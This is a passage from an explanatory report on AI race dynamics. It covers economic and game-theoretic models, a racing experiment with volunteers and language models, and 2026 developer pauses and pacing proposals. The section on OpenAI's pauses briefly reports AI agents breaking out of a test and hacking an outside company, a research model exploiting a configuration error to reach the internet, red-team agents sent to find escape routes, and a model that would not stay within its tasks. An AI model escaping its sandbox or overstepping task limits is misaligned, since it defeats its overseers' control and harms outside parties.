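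It matters as much how decisive an early arrival would be, which Gan inferred from the assumed racing speed without any market data. If it were half as decisive, the same three developers would spend 8% of their compute on research and face a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it were twice as decisive, they would spend as much compute as they could on research and face an 81% chance.

The common rule is hard to imagine in practice. Developers would spend only 0.06% of their compute on research, which is close to a halt at first. They still finish in 69 months only because their total compute grows almost 3,000-fold in that time, so 0.06% of it at the end is more than all the compute they had at the start. Companies might not keep doubling their data centres for almost six years while barely improving their models. The rule that adds at most a year is easier to imagine, but it removes 28 points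 of risk instead of 69.

### What slows the race in Gan's model

One developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. If one cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves. The two rivals slow down because each now has nearly an even chance of winning the prize, and so less to gain from extra speed. If the prize were smaller, they might respond to mild restraint by speeding up.

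Publishing everything would work much better. If every developer released its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the prize would no longer reward speed. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's AI, so the developer would weigh all the added hazard against its own gain from finishing sooner. Both forces would disappear, and the developers would slow to the pace of the common rule without enforcement. In practice, though, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The calculation also covers only loss of control, not the harm that criminals or hostile governments could do with the published findings.

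The White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge that six companies signed in September 2026, sets no limit on speed, so in the model each developer still has as much to gain from hurrying as before. Its audits might still lead to more safety work. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The developers would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which would cancel part of the benefit. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring the chance down to 4.1%. Gan did not model the monitoring itself, so the calculation omits any benefit from an audit that persuaded a board to hold back a dangerous AI system.

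Having fewer competitors also reduces the danger. With two developers instead of three, research falls to 11% and the chance of catastrophe to 53%. With four or five, the chance of catastrophe is 81%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result. Gan gives every added developer its own compute, whereas this paper divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms and finds that dividing it further shifts resources from safety to speed. In some of the paper's cases, mergers make people better off. However, a merged developer would also have fewer rivals to check how it used its AI, and neither model counts this drawback.

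### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter anyone

The analysis so far has assumed that a developer would lose only what it owns in a catastrophe. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, explains why competitors might not stop even if they would lose far more.

In Tan's model, two players must each decide whether to deploy advanced AI first. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and worth *V* to the leader. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*, including the one who stayed out. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

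leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

In an invented example, deployment costs 10, a safe AI is worth 50 to the leader, the chance of safety is 80% and a disaster costs each player 400. The leader expects 40 − 80 − 10 = −50, and the follower expects −80. Each would rather lead than follow, even though leading has a negative expected payoff and both would get 0 if nobody deployed. If the disaster costs 800 instead, the expected payoffs fall to −130 and −160, but leading is still better by 30.

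Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example, it covers every AI worth between 12.5 and 112.5. Below 12.5, players have no reason to go first, and above 112.5, deploying brings an expected gain. Doubling the harm from a disaster raises the upper limit to 212.5, because more deployments then carry an expected loss while the incentive to go first stays the same. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms race for an AI with a negative expected value once their market exceeds a critical size.

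The problem gets worse when a player believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a player in the example thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 75% chance. By its own estimate, going first cuts the chance of disaster by five percentage points. That reduction is worth 20 to the player, which is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even a worthless AI to keep its rival from going first. This motive gets stronger as the disaster it fears gets larger.

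Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the leader post a deposit that it loses if it deploys without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to close the suicide region, and Tan admits nobody could pay that if *D* is the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits would still narrow the region. The other remedy is to share the prize, and in the example the follower would have to receive about 47% of it.

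The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the follower faces the same chance of disaster as the leader. This means that if one player holds back, the other deploys at once and with the same precautions. Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows why this assumption matters. Deterrence works in a nuclear standoff because holding back prevents the disaster. A side that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so waiting is worth roughly 0 instead of −80. With the other figures unchanged, a first strike would need a prize of at least 112.5, and this threshold rises as the disaster gets worse.

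### When pausing is in a state's own interest

In Roussel and colleagues' model of two states that race or pause, pausing somewhat lowers the risk of catastrophe, so the prospect of a terrible enough disaster can stop the race. The 15% risk of catastrophe when a racing state wins is a judgement, and the surveys behind it range from a median of about 5% for human extinction to 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes. The word "pause" is slightly misleading, because a state that pauses can still win, only more slowly and with no risk of catastrophe. This makes pausing look better than it might be in practice.

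A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. *W* is the winner's advantage, which resembles enmity in the 2013 model. *C* has no upper limit, so a catastrophe can be much worse than a safe loss.

Suppose the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything. If one pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing, but doing so creates a 12% chance of catastrophe. By the paper's formulas, racing is then worthwhile only if *C* is below about 1.6. Pausing does much less for a state whose rival is already racing. It lowers the state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, because the rival will probably win anyway. A state therefore pauses alone only if *C* is above about 8.9.

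Between those values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and will race if it doesn't. Racing is less attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller, as these figures show. They apply when neither state is ahead, come from the same formulas, and assume the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
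|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | never | 2.0 |

A clear lead also makes a pause easier to reach. If *W* is 1 and one state leads by slightly more than the other could gain by racing, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once *C* passes about 1.4. Between 1.4 and about 3.6, the laggard takes advantage of the leader's caution and races alone. Above that, the laggard pauses too. Evenly matched states would need a *C* of 8.9 before each could be sure the other would pause.

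A government's decision to keep racing depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is growing, and cite open letters, new safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence shows concern among voters and experts more clearly than it shows what a government would give up. Tan expects even a limited AI disaster to have little effect on the race, since winning would still be worth as much.

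### Rivals who can respond to each other

The players in Tan's model and the states in Roussel and colleagues' model each choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that the firms can't influence. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle, and the danger grows the further that firm goes above that level. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

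In one illustration, safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Each unit of progress raises a firm's own profits by 2 and lowers its rival's by 1. If both firms go at top speed instead of keeping to the safe pace, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. When the hazard of racing is below 0.5, both firms find the extra growth worth the danger, and no threat or promise can make them keep to the safe pace permanently. If only one firm speeds up, its profits grow faster by 0.5 × 2 = 1, because its rival's progress is no faster than before. When the hazard is above 1, even a firm with a reckless rival does better to hold at the safe level for a while, so the race cannot go on forever.

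Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may settle into either pattern. Both would be better off keeping to the safe pace, and each will do so if it expects the other to do the same in response. One way to sustain this is the threat that if either firm exceeds the safe pace, both will race from then on. A firm that slows down without that understanding gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

In this middle range, the threat works only if the firms can see each other's progress soon enough. Suppose a firm can hide a new model for six months. By sprinting, it can gain three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Tan is less hopeful about monitoring. He argues that it might calm a race early on, but that a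 laggard that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe AI first. Their conclusions differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning profits after one breaks away, so they have something to lose in a renewed race, whereas in Tan's model the first deployment ends the contest.

Even firms willing to keep to the safe pace will race if capability is already too far ahead of safety, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining in danger in the meantime. An agreement to slow down could therefore come too late, even if it would once have been in both firms' interests.

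Safety knowledge can also encourage risk-taking. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better. After a discovery that makes the powerful version somewhat safer, a state may use that version when it would otherwise have chosen the weaker one, and the total risk may rise. Further safety improvements are certain to reduce the danger only once the technology is already fairly safe. Gan finds a milder version of this effect, in which racing developers speed up when safety research becomes more productive, cancelling between 26% and 34% of the gain.

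The states' positions also affect whether they wait. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level can hope to win fairly, but one who is slightly behind may see cutting a corner as the only way to win. In the model, the laggard does this only when the rivals are very hostile and it is fairly capable. Helping such a laggard catch up can make both sides safer, but if the rivals are only moderately hostile, it makes both sides less safe.

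### Why the models disagree

The models differ mostly in what they assume will happen if one competitor holds back.

| Model | If one competitor holds back alone | What can slow or stop the race |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | The rival deploys anyway, and the chance of disaster stays the same | A large deposit from the leader, or a shared prize |
| Roussel and colleagues | The chance of catastrophe falls slightly, from 15% to about 12% for level states | A catastrophe that is bad enough compared with the winner's advantage |
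| Gan | The rivals slow a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57% | A common rule, or immediate publication of all findings |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A leader that keeps to the safe level removes the danger until its rival catches up | A high hazard, or a credible threat to resume racing |
| Stafford and colleagues | It learns to use the technology more safely, but its rival may use it first | Less hostility, or a laggard too far behind to gamble |

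In Roussel and colleagues' model, a worse disaster can deter a state from racing even if the state's own restraint reduces the risk only slightly. This isn't true of the players in Tan's model. When two states are evenly matched, one that pauses alone lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly three percentage points, so the catastrophe has to be extremely bad before that reduction outweighs the lost chance of victory. But if its rival is sure to pause too, the state raises the chance from 0 to 12% by racing, so a much smaller catastrophe is enough to deter it.

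Tan attributes the difference to timing. He contrasts his result with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which cooperation is stable if the harm from an AI disaster would exceed the first mover's gain. He argues that their players are choosing whether to start racing, while his are already racing and take the rival's acceleration for granted. But players who are already racing can still affect each other if the race lasts long enough for one to see the other slow down and respond. Tan's assumption fits best in the final weeks, when one deployment might decide the race, and Fudenberg and Koh's fits the years before that.

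When developers are as close in capability as those of late 2026, one company's pause would remove little of the danger, because others would be at almost the same level. Restraint therefore works only in models where rivals also slow down and each company can see that the others have.

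## Whether people, language models and companies race as the models predict

Race models assume that every competitor calculates what it stands to gain and acts accordingly. People often don't, and companies have employees, customers and reputations that most of the models leave out. Two researchers have tested part of the theory by having volunteers race each other in a simple game. The AI developers' decisions in 2026 are a less rigorous test, because nobody controlled the conditions and the companies supplied most of the facts.

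### A race between volunteers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026. They recruited people online and put them in pairs, where each person ran a company competing with the other's to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so players could not know when the game would end. It was expected to last nine rounds. The company that went furthest won 100 points, and companies that tied got 50 each.

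A winner that had chosen Unsafe could lose all its points. Domingos and Han set a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% for each race and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing its points. Players who tied each faced the same kind of risk, but a loser faced none.

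These rules reward a player for being slightly less careful than its rival. A player could expect the following points from a nine-round race, calculated from the rules.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, and its rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

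One Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival that never makes one, and it has little downside even when the maximum risk is 90%. The trailing team in the 2013 model is likewise tempted to undercut the leader. But if both players keep undercutting each other until neither ever chooses Safe, they do much worse at the two higher risk levels than if both had been careful. At 10% they do slightly better, so pairs playing at that level had no real conflict between speed and safety.

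Domingos and Han registered their two main predictions before they collected the data, and neither was borne out. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but people chose Unsafe almost equally often at both levels. They also expected people who accepted riskier gambles in a preliminary test to choose Unsafe more often, but found no significant link. They added the 10% races later to see whether a lower risk would produce a clearer difference.

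The first failure is also awkward for the theory. In an evolutionary model of the game, simulated players copy strategies that earn more than their own. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model, at its standard settings, predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The volunteers' Unsafe choices showed no such sharp drop between 60% and 90%. Domingos and Han got the model to resemble the data by making the simulated players almost indifferent to how much a strategy earned and more likely to switch at random. With that much noise in the model, the resemblance is weak evidence that people weighed the payoffs.

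#### Imitation and falling behind

Domingos and Han then searched for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants, and the clearest was imitation. In their fullest regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe rather than Safe in the previous round (coefficients of 0.61 to 0.64). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. These figures apply to players who were level with their rivals and had just chosen Safe.

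The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The coefficient, −0.30, is barely significant, since chance alone would produce one that large about one time in 20. It isn't significant in a regression that leaves out players' first-round choices. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the combined estimates link a bigger lead to slightly more Unsafe play.

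Players who were behind may also have chosen Unsafe for a simpler reason. A loser never faces the setback, so a player who is sure to lose earns an extra 1.4 points a round by choosing Unsafe and risks nothing. Some players may have noticed this, and their choices would look the same as choices driven by a fear of falling behind. A losing AI developer still faces risk, since its models can do damage without ever being the best.

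These patterns are associations, and Domingos and Han warn against treating the coefficients as the effect of a single move, because a player's choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far. Every volunteer also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the extra points.

The biggest difference between the game and the AI race is that a setback in the game wiped out only the winner's points, whereas a loss of control over advanced AI could ruin both companies and everyone else. Tan disagrees with Roussel's team about whether the prospect of a shared disaster would stop a race, and the game can't settle the question because it didn't include one. Still, people facing a 90% maximum risk to their *own* winnings were no more careful than people facing 60%, which is discouraging for anyone who expects a larger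 danger to produce more caution by itself.

### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham, Domingos, Han and colleagues reported how often language models chose Unsafe when they played the game. Over the first five rounds, people chose it 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. Another small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, was close to the human average at 54%, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

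The models' play also varied less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 records of play by similarity and found eleven common patterns. People's records appeared in all eleven, while every record from Opus 5 fell into just two, and in both of those each side chose Safe in the first round. The models played against copies of themselves, which probably made their play more uniform, because a model that tends to open with Safe faces an opponent that does the same, and neither gives the other a reason to change.

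People and Sonnet 5 responded mainly to the rival's last move. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the companies, and two Gemini models' choices depended more on the maximum risk. A researcher who used GPT-5-nano or one of these Gemini models in place of human subjects could therefore match the human average but still get people's reasons for racing wrong.

It isn't clear how well the models could follow the game. Pham and colleagues gave a long comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. In another test, they replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the same game through several stories. Changing the story moved the share of Unsafe choices by as much as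 34 percentage points when P meant Safe, but made no difference when Q meant Safe. Larger models may well do better, but these results are a reason to check that a model can follow the game before inferring a strategy from its choices.

Instructions also affected how often models chose Unsafe. In races among three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, leaders chose Unsafe 20% of the time and those in last place 33%, which fits the worry that laggards take more risks. When one sentence in the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, leaders chose Unsafe more often (63%) than those in last place (50%).

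### Role-play

Role-play exercises have more room for politics. In one, Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies during an imagined period of rapid AI progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. It reports that races tended to destabilise the imagined world. International agreements came up repeatedly, but so did doubts about whether they would hold. Cybersecurity and sudden crises could also change the course of a game.

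The exercise is useful for finding moves, such as treaties and theft, that a choice between Safe and Unsafe leaves out. It is poor evidence of how often such moves would happen. Its designers had to decide in advance how AI would progress and what a race could lead to, and the lessons come from facilitators' experience rather than a controlled comparison. Players also know that no real company or country is at stake.

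### What the companies did in 2026

In the 2013 model, the larger a developer's lead, the more precautions it can take without losing the race. Anthropic adopted a policy much like this in February 2026. It had previously promised to delay models that could cause a catastrophe. Under the new version, it would delay them "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted from Axios in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. The commitment to delay therefore doesn't apply in a close race, which is when danger is greatest in the 2013 model if developers can see each other's capabilities.

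Anthropic's conduct that spring fits the same rule, because a company several months ahead can give up some of its lead and stay ahead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

#### OpenAI's two pauses

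OpenAI slowed down after its AI agents broke out of a test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules.

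The August pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI said the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI sent teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and routes to the live internet. OpenAI closed these before it resumed training with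 internet access barred. OpenAI alone decided when it was ready to resume, and the public learned of the restart on 23 October. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, and according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had not verified that OpenAI had fixed them.

OpenAI also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of November.

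#### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, which he said Anthropic would extend if necessary. Anthropic delayed the work to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. In the essay that Lotz (2026) summarised in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that, unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay did not follow a security incident or a credible fear of one.

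As well as delaying its next model, Anthropic moved more staff to safety and security work. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees and was now transferring more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its existing models stayed on sale, and Claude Fable 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier.

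Under its February policy, Anthropic could have cited the close race as a reason to carry on, since it was level with OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. It chose to wait, showing more restraint than its policy required or the lead formula predicts.

#### How much a short pause costs

In Gan's scenario, a racing developer gains as much as it loses by waiting a month, so a six-week delay is compatible with racing at full speed. A year's delay would be much harder to reconcile with it.

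At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a complete halt of 11 days would set a developer back 0.4 points, and one of six weeks would set it back 1.6. The actual losses are probably smaller because other research went on. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length could change who is first in a particular month, but it is much shorter than the year or two he hopes to gain from pacing.

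The stage a developer delays matters as much as the length of the delay. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales but can still use the model for its own research, so the race to build the next one need not slow. Delaying pretraining does slow that race. Among the publicly known decisions of 2026, OpenAI's interrupted training runs and Anthropic's postponed one are therefore stronger evidence against the prediction that companies will race than the releases either company put off.

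OpenAI may also have paused to protect its reputation. Its agents had attacked outside companies, and it has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, so it had its own reasons to stop even if it cared little about a catastrophe. Anthropic's delay is more interesting because no such incident prompted it.

Google seems to have carried on while its rivals paused. It released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which collected hostile reactions to Amodei's essay. Roussel and colleagues' model includes this pattern, in which leaders slow down and a laggard takes advantage. But a model released in October had finished training earlier, so the release dates can't show whether Google sped up in response to the pauses.

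### The proposals to slow down

In September, before most of these decisions, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that all developers should improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of powerful ones, but that researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two because they can study how current models misbehave.

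Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether the developer kept its promises. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation between competitors difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI later made the same commitment. The second step is a common rule, and Amodei wrote that it would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

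#### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. No court can enforce the Accord, and it leaves the incentive to hurry in place, as Gan found. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still sees it as a starting point, because the signatories also agreed to establish safety standards, which they could use to set common limits.

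#### A law with a waiting period

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. Developers would have to assess the dangers before they trained a frontier model or used it internally. The law would also let regulators block training as well as sales.

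Under the speed limit, a developer that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. People could study the new model in the meantime. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which exempts safety research.

If a model needs 180 days to help build its successor, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only 8%, and a 90-day wait by 50%. If AI becomes so good at research that the work takes one day, the wait makes up almost all of the cycle. A developer could then go through at most 24 generations of models a year with the 14-day rule and four with the 90-day rule, compared with 365 without any wait. (The build times are invented.) The rule would slow development a little now and a great deal in the situation that Amodei fears. However, it limits only the number of generations, not how much each one improves on the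 last.

#### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could leave people without real control if it were so far beyond them that they could not understand what it was doing. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and cross each one only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved.

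OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards a threshold by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that narrows each next word down to 10 equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores on 22 November, although he acknowledged that doing so would help competitors see where the company stood.

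Perplexity scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, as thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining, which perplexity does not capture, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Developers also divide text into pieces differently and test on different texts, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests.

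The Information reported in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* that Altman had taken employees through three pacing proposals under discussion in the industry, and predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree would be hard. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should decide, with OpenAI's plan relying on agreement among the developers and Anthropic's on law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's plan names no first limit, no one to verify compliance and no penalty for breaking the agreement. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

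OpenAI's best argument is that a developer that slows down on its own can't tell whether the others are slowing down too. It says its September pause hurt its competitive position. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have the same problem when they can hide their progress. A shared measure of progress, even a crude one, would make it easier for each developer to slow down when the others do.

### Restraint, or a leader protecting its position

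A company near the front of a race gains from a rule that slows everybody, because rivals then have less chance to overtake. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, directly criticized Amodei on these grounds, arguing that rules only companies with large legal teams can satisfy would let the established developers write the terms and shut everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei discussed controlling AI at length but never discussed controlling the officials who could switch it off.

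The timing also gives reason for suspicion. Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and it presented the training delay as evidence of responsible leadership. Tech Trenches, a personal blog, found that Anthropic had already listed the same delay as a risk in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, with a warning that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but the rise can't be credited to the announcement because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

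The prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that misleads investors in one can face legal action. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something in its schedule. But no outsider saw the original, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to start training. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic gave up six weeks for safety or the project would have run late anyway.

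Some of Amodei's proposals would be odd in a plan to protect Anthropic's market. He wants regulators to be able to stop Anthropic's own training runs. He opposes a federal law that would prevent states from passing stricter ones, and he says obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. An established company that wanted protection from newcomers with little burden on itself would more naturally ask for one national standard and immunity from lawsuits for anyone who met it.

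Anthropic wants to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on the industry but has accepted only 14 days for itself. In most of the race models, a sincere developer would behave this way, because waiting together achieves much more than waiting alone. A cynical leader would also prefer the common rule, so the difference between the two periods doesn't show which kind of company Anthropic is.

Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" for his theory of why a careful company should stay near the front. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. If this works, precautions help a developer attract talent and slow it down less, which lowers the risk in the 2013 model. But the evidence for it is Amodei's own experience of recruiting,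 and thezvi suggests in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in may exaggerate how much they care about safety.

thezvi has a more basic objection, which is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence at the same time as it encourages them to be careful. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He also says that a race to the top still works, with less force, for a company that isn't leading. How much force it loses is the crux. If second place is nearly as good for spreading safety practices, the theory is a poor reason to fight for first.

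Outside evaluators could settle some of these doubts by confirming when a training run was due to begin and how the company used the delay. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given evaluators some access, but thezvi reports that neither has let them see everything an employee could, partly to protect trade secrets.

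## What the winner would have won

How hard developers race depends on how much they think winning is worth. Roussel and colleagues rate the winner's advantage from 0 to 1, based partly on how quickly winning leads to military power. A rating of 1 implies something close to a decisive strategic advantage, and people disagree about whether the winner would gain one.

### How it differs from other leads

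Under Bostrom's definition, the holder of a decisive strategic advantage must have technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as Mateusz quotes it in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis. How much advantage is enough depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. The power to destroy may also fall short of domination, since the maker of an engineered plague could kill billions of people without gaining any control over the survivors.

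A commercial lead is much less than this. A company with most of the world's AI customers still pays taxes and obeys courts. A benchmark lead is only a higher score on a set of tests. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, a lead that no government could turn directly into power over another.

A military edge helps to win battles, but it may not win wars or settle who governs afterwards. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume commissioned by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer the disputed territory of Nagorno-Karabakh but gave it no hold over larger neighbours.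 The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, as Mateusz points out, but still couldn't keep its chosen side in power.

### The argument for a decisive lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first developer of superintelligence could dominate everyone else. The argument has three premises:

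1. AI speeds up AI research, so the developer with the best AI improves it fastest.
2. The resulting lead grows faster than rivals can close it by copying.
3. The leader can convert its lead into power over others before anyone catches up.

If any of these claims is false, the winner gets less. Mateusz also distinguishes between whether an AI could ever confer such an advantage and whether the United States could build one soon enough to justify the investment. A person can accept that such an AI is possible in theory and still think a national project to build it would fail.

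### Whether AI speeds up its own development

AI agents already do much of the engineering behind new models, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes as arguably the early stage of a feedback loop. Many researchers expect the loop to become much stronger. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, more than half of the AI experts who answered saw at least an even chance that, once AI outperformed people at most tasks, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years.

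The loop has not yet visibly sped up improvement in the best models. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. If each model greatly shortened the work on the next, the line should curve upwards.

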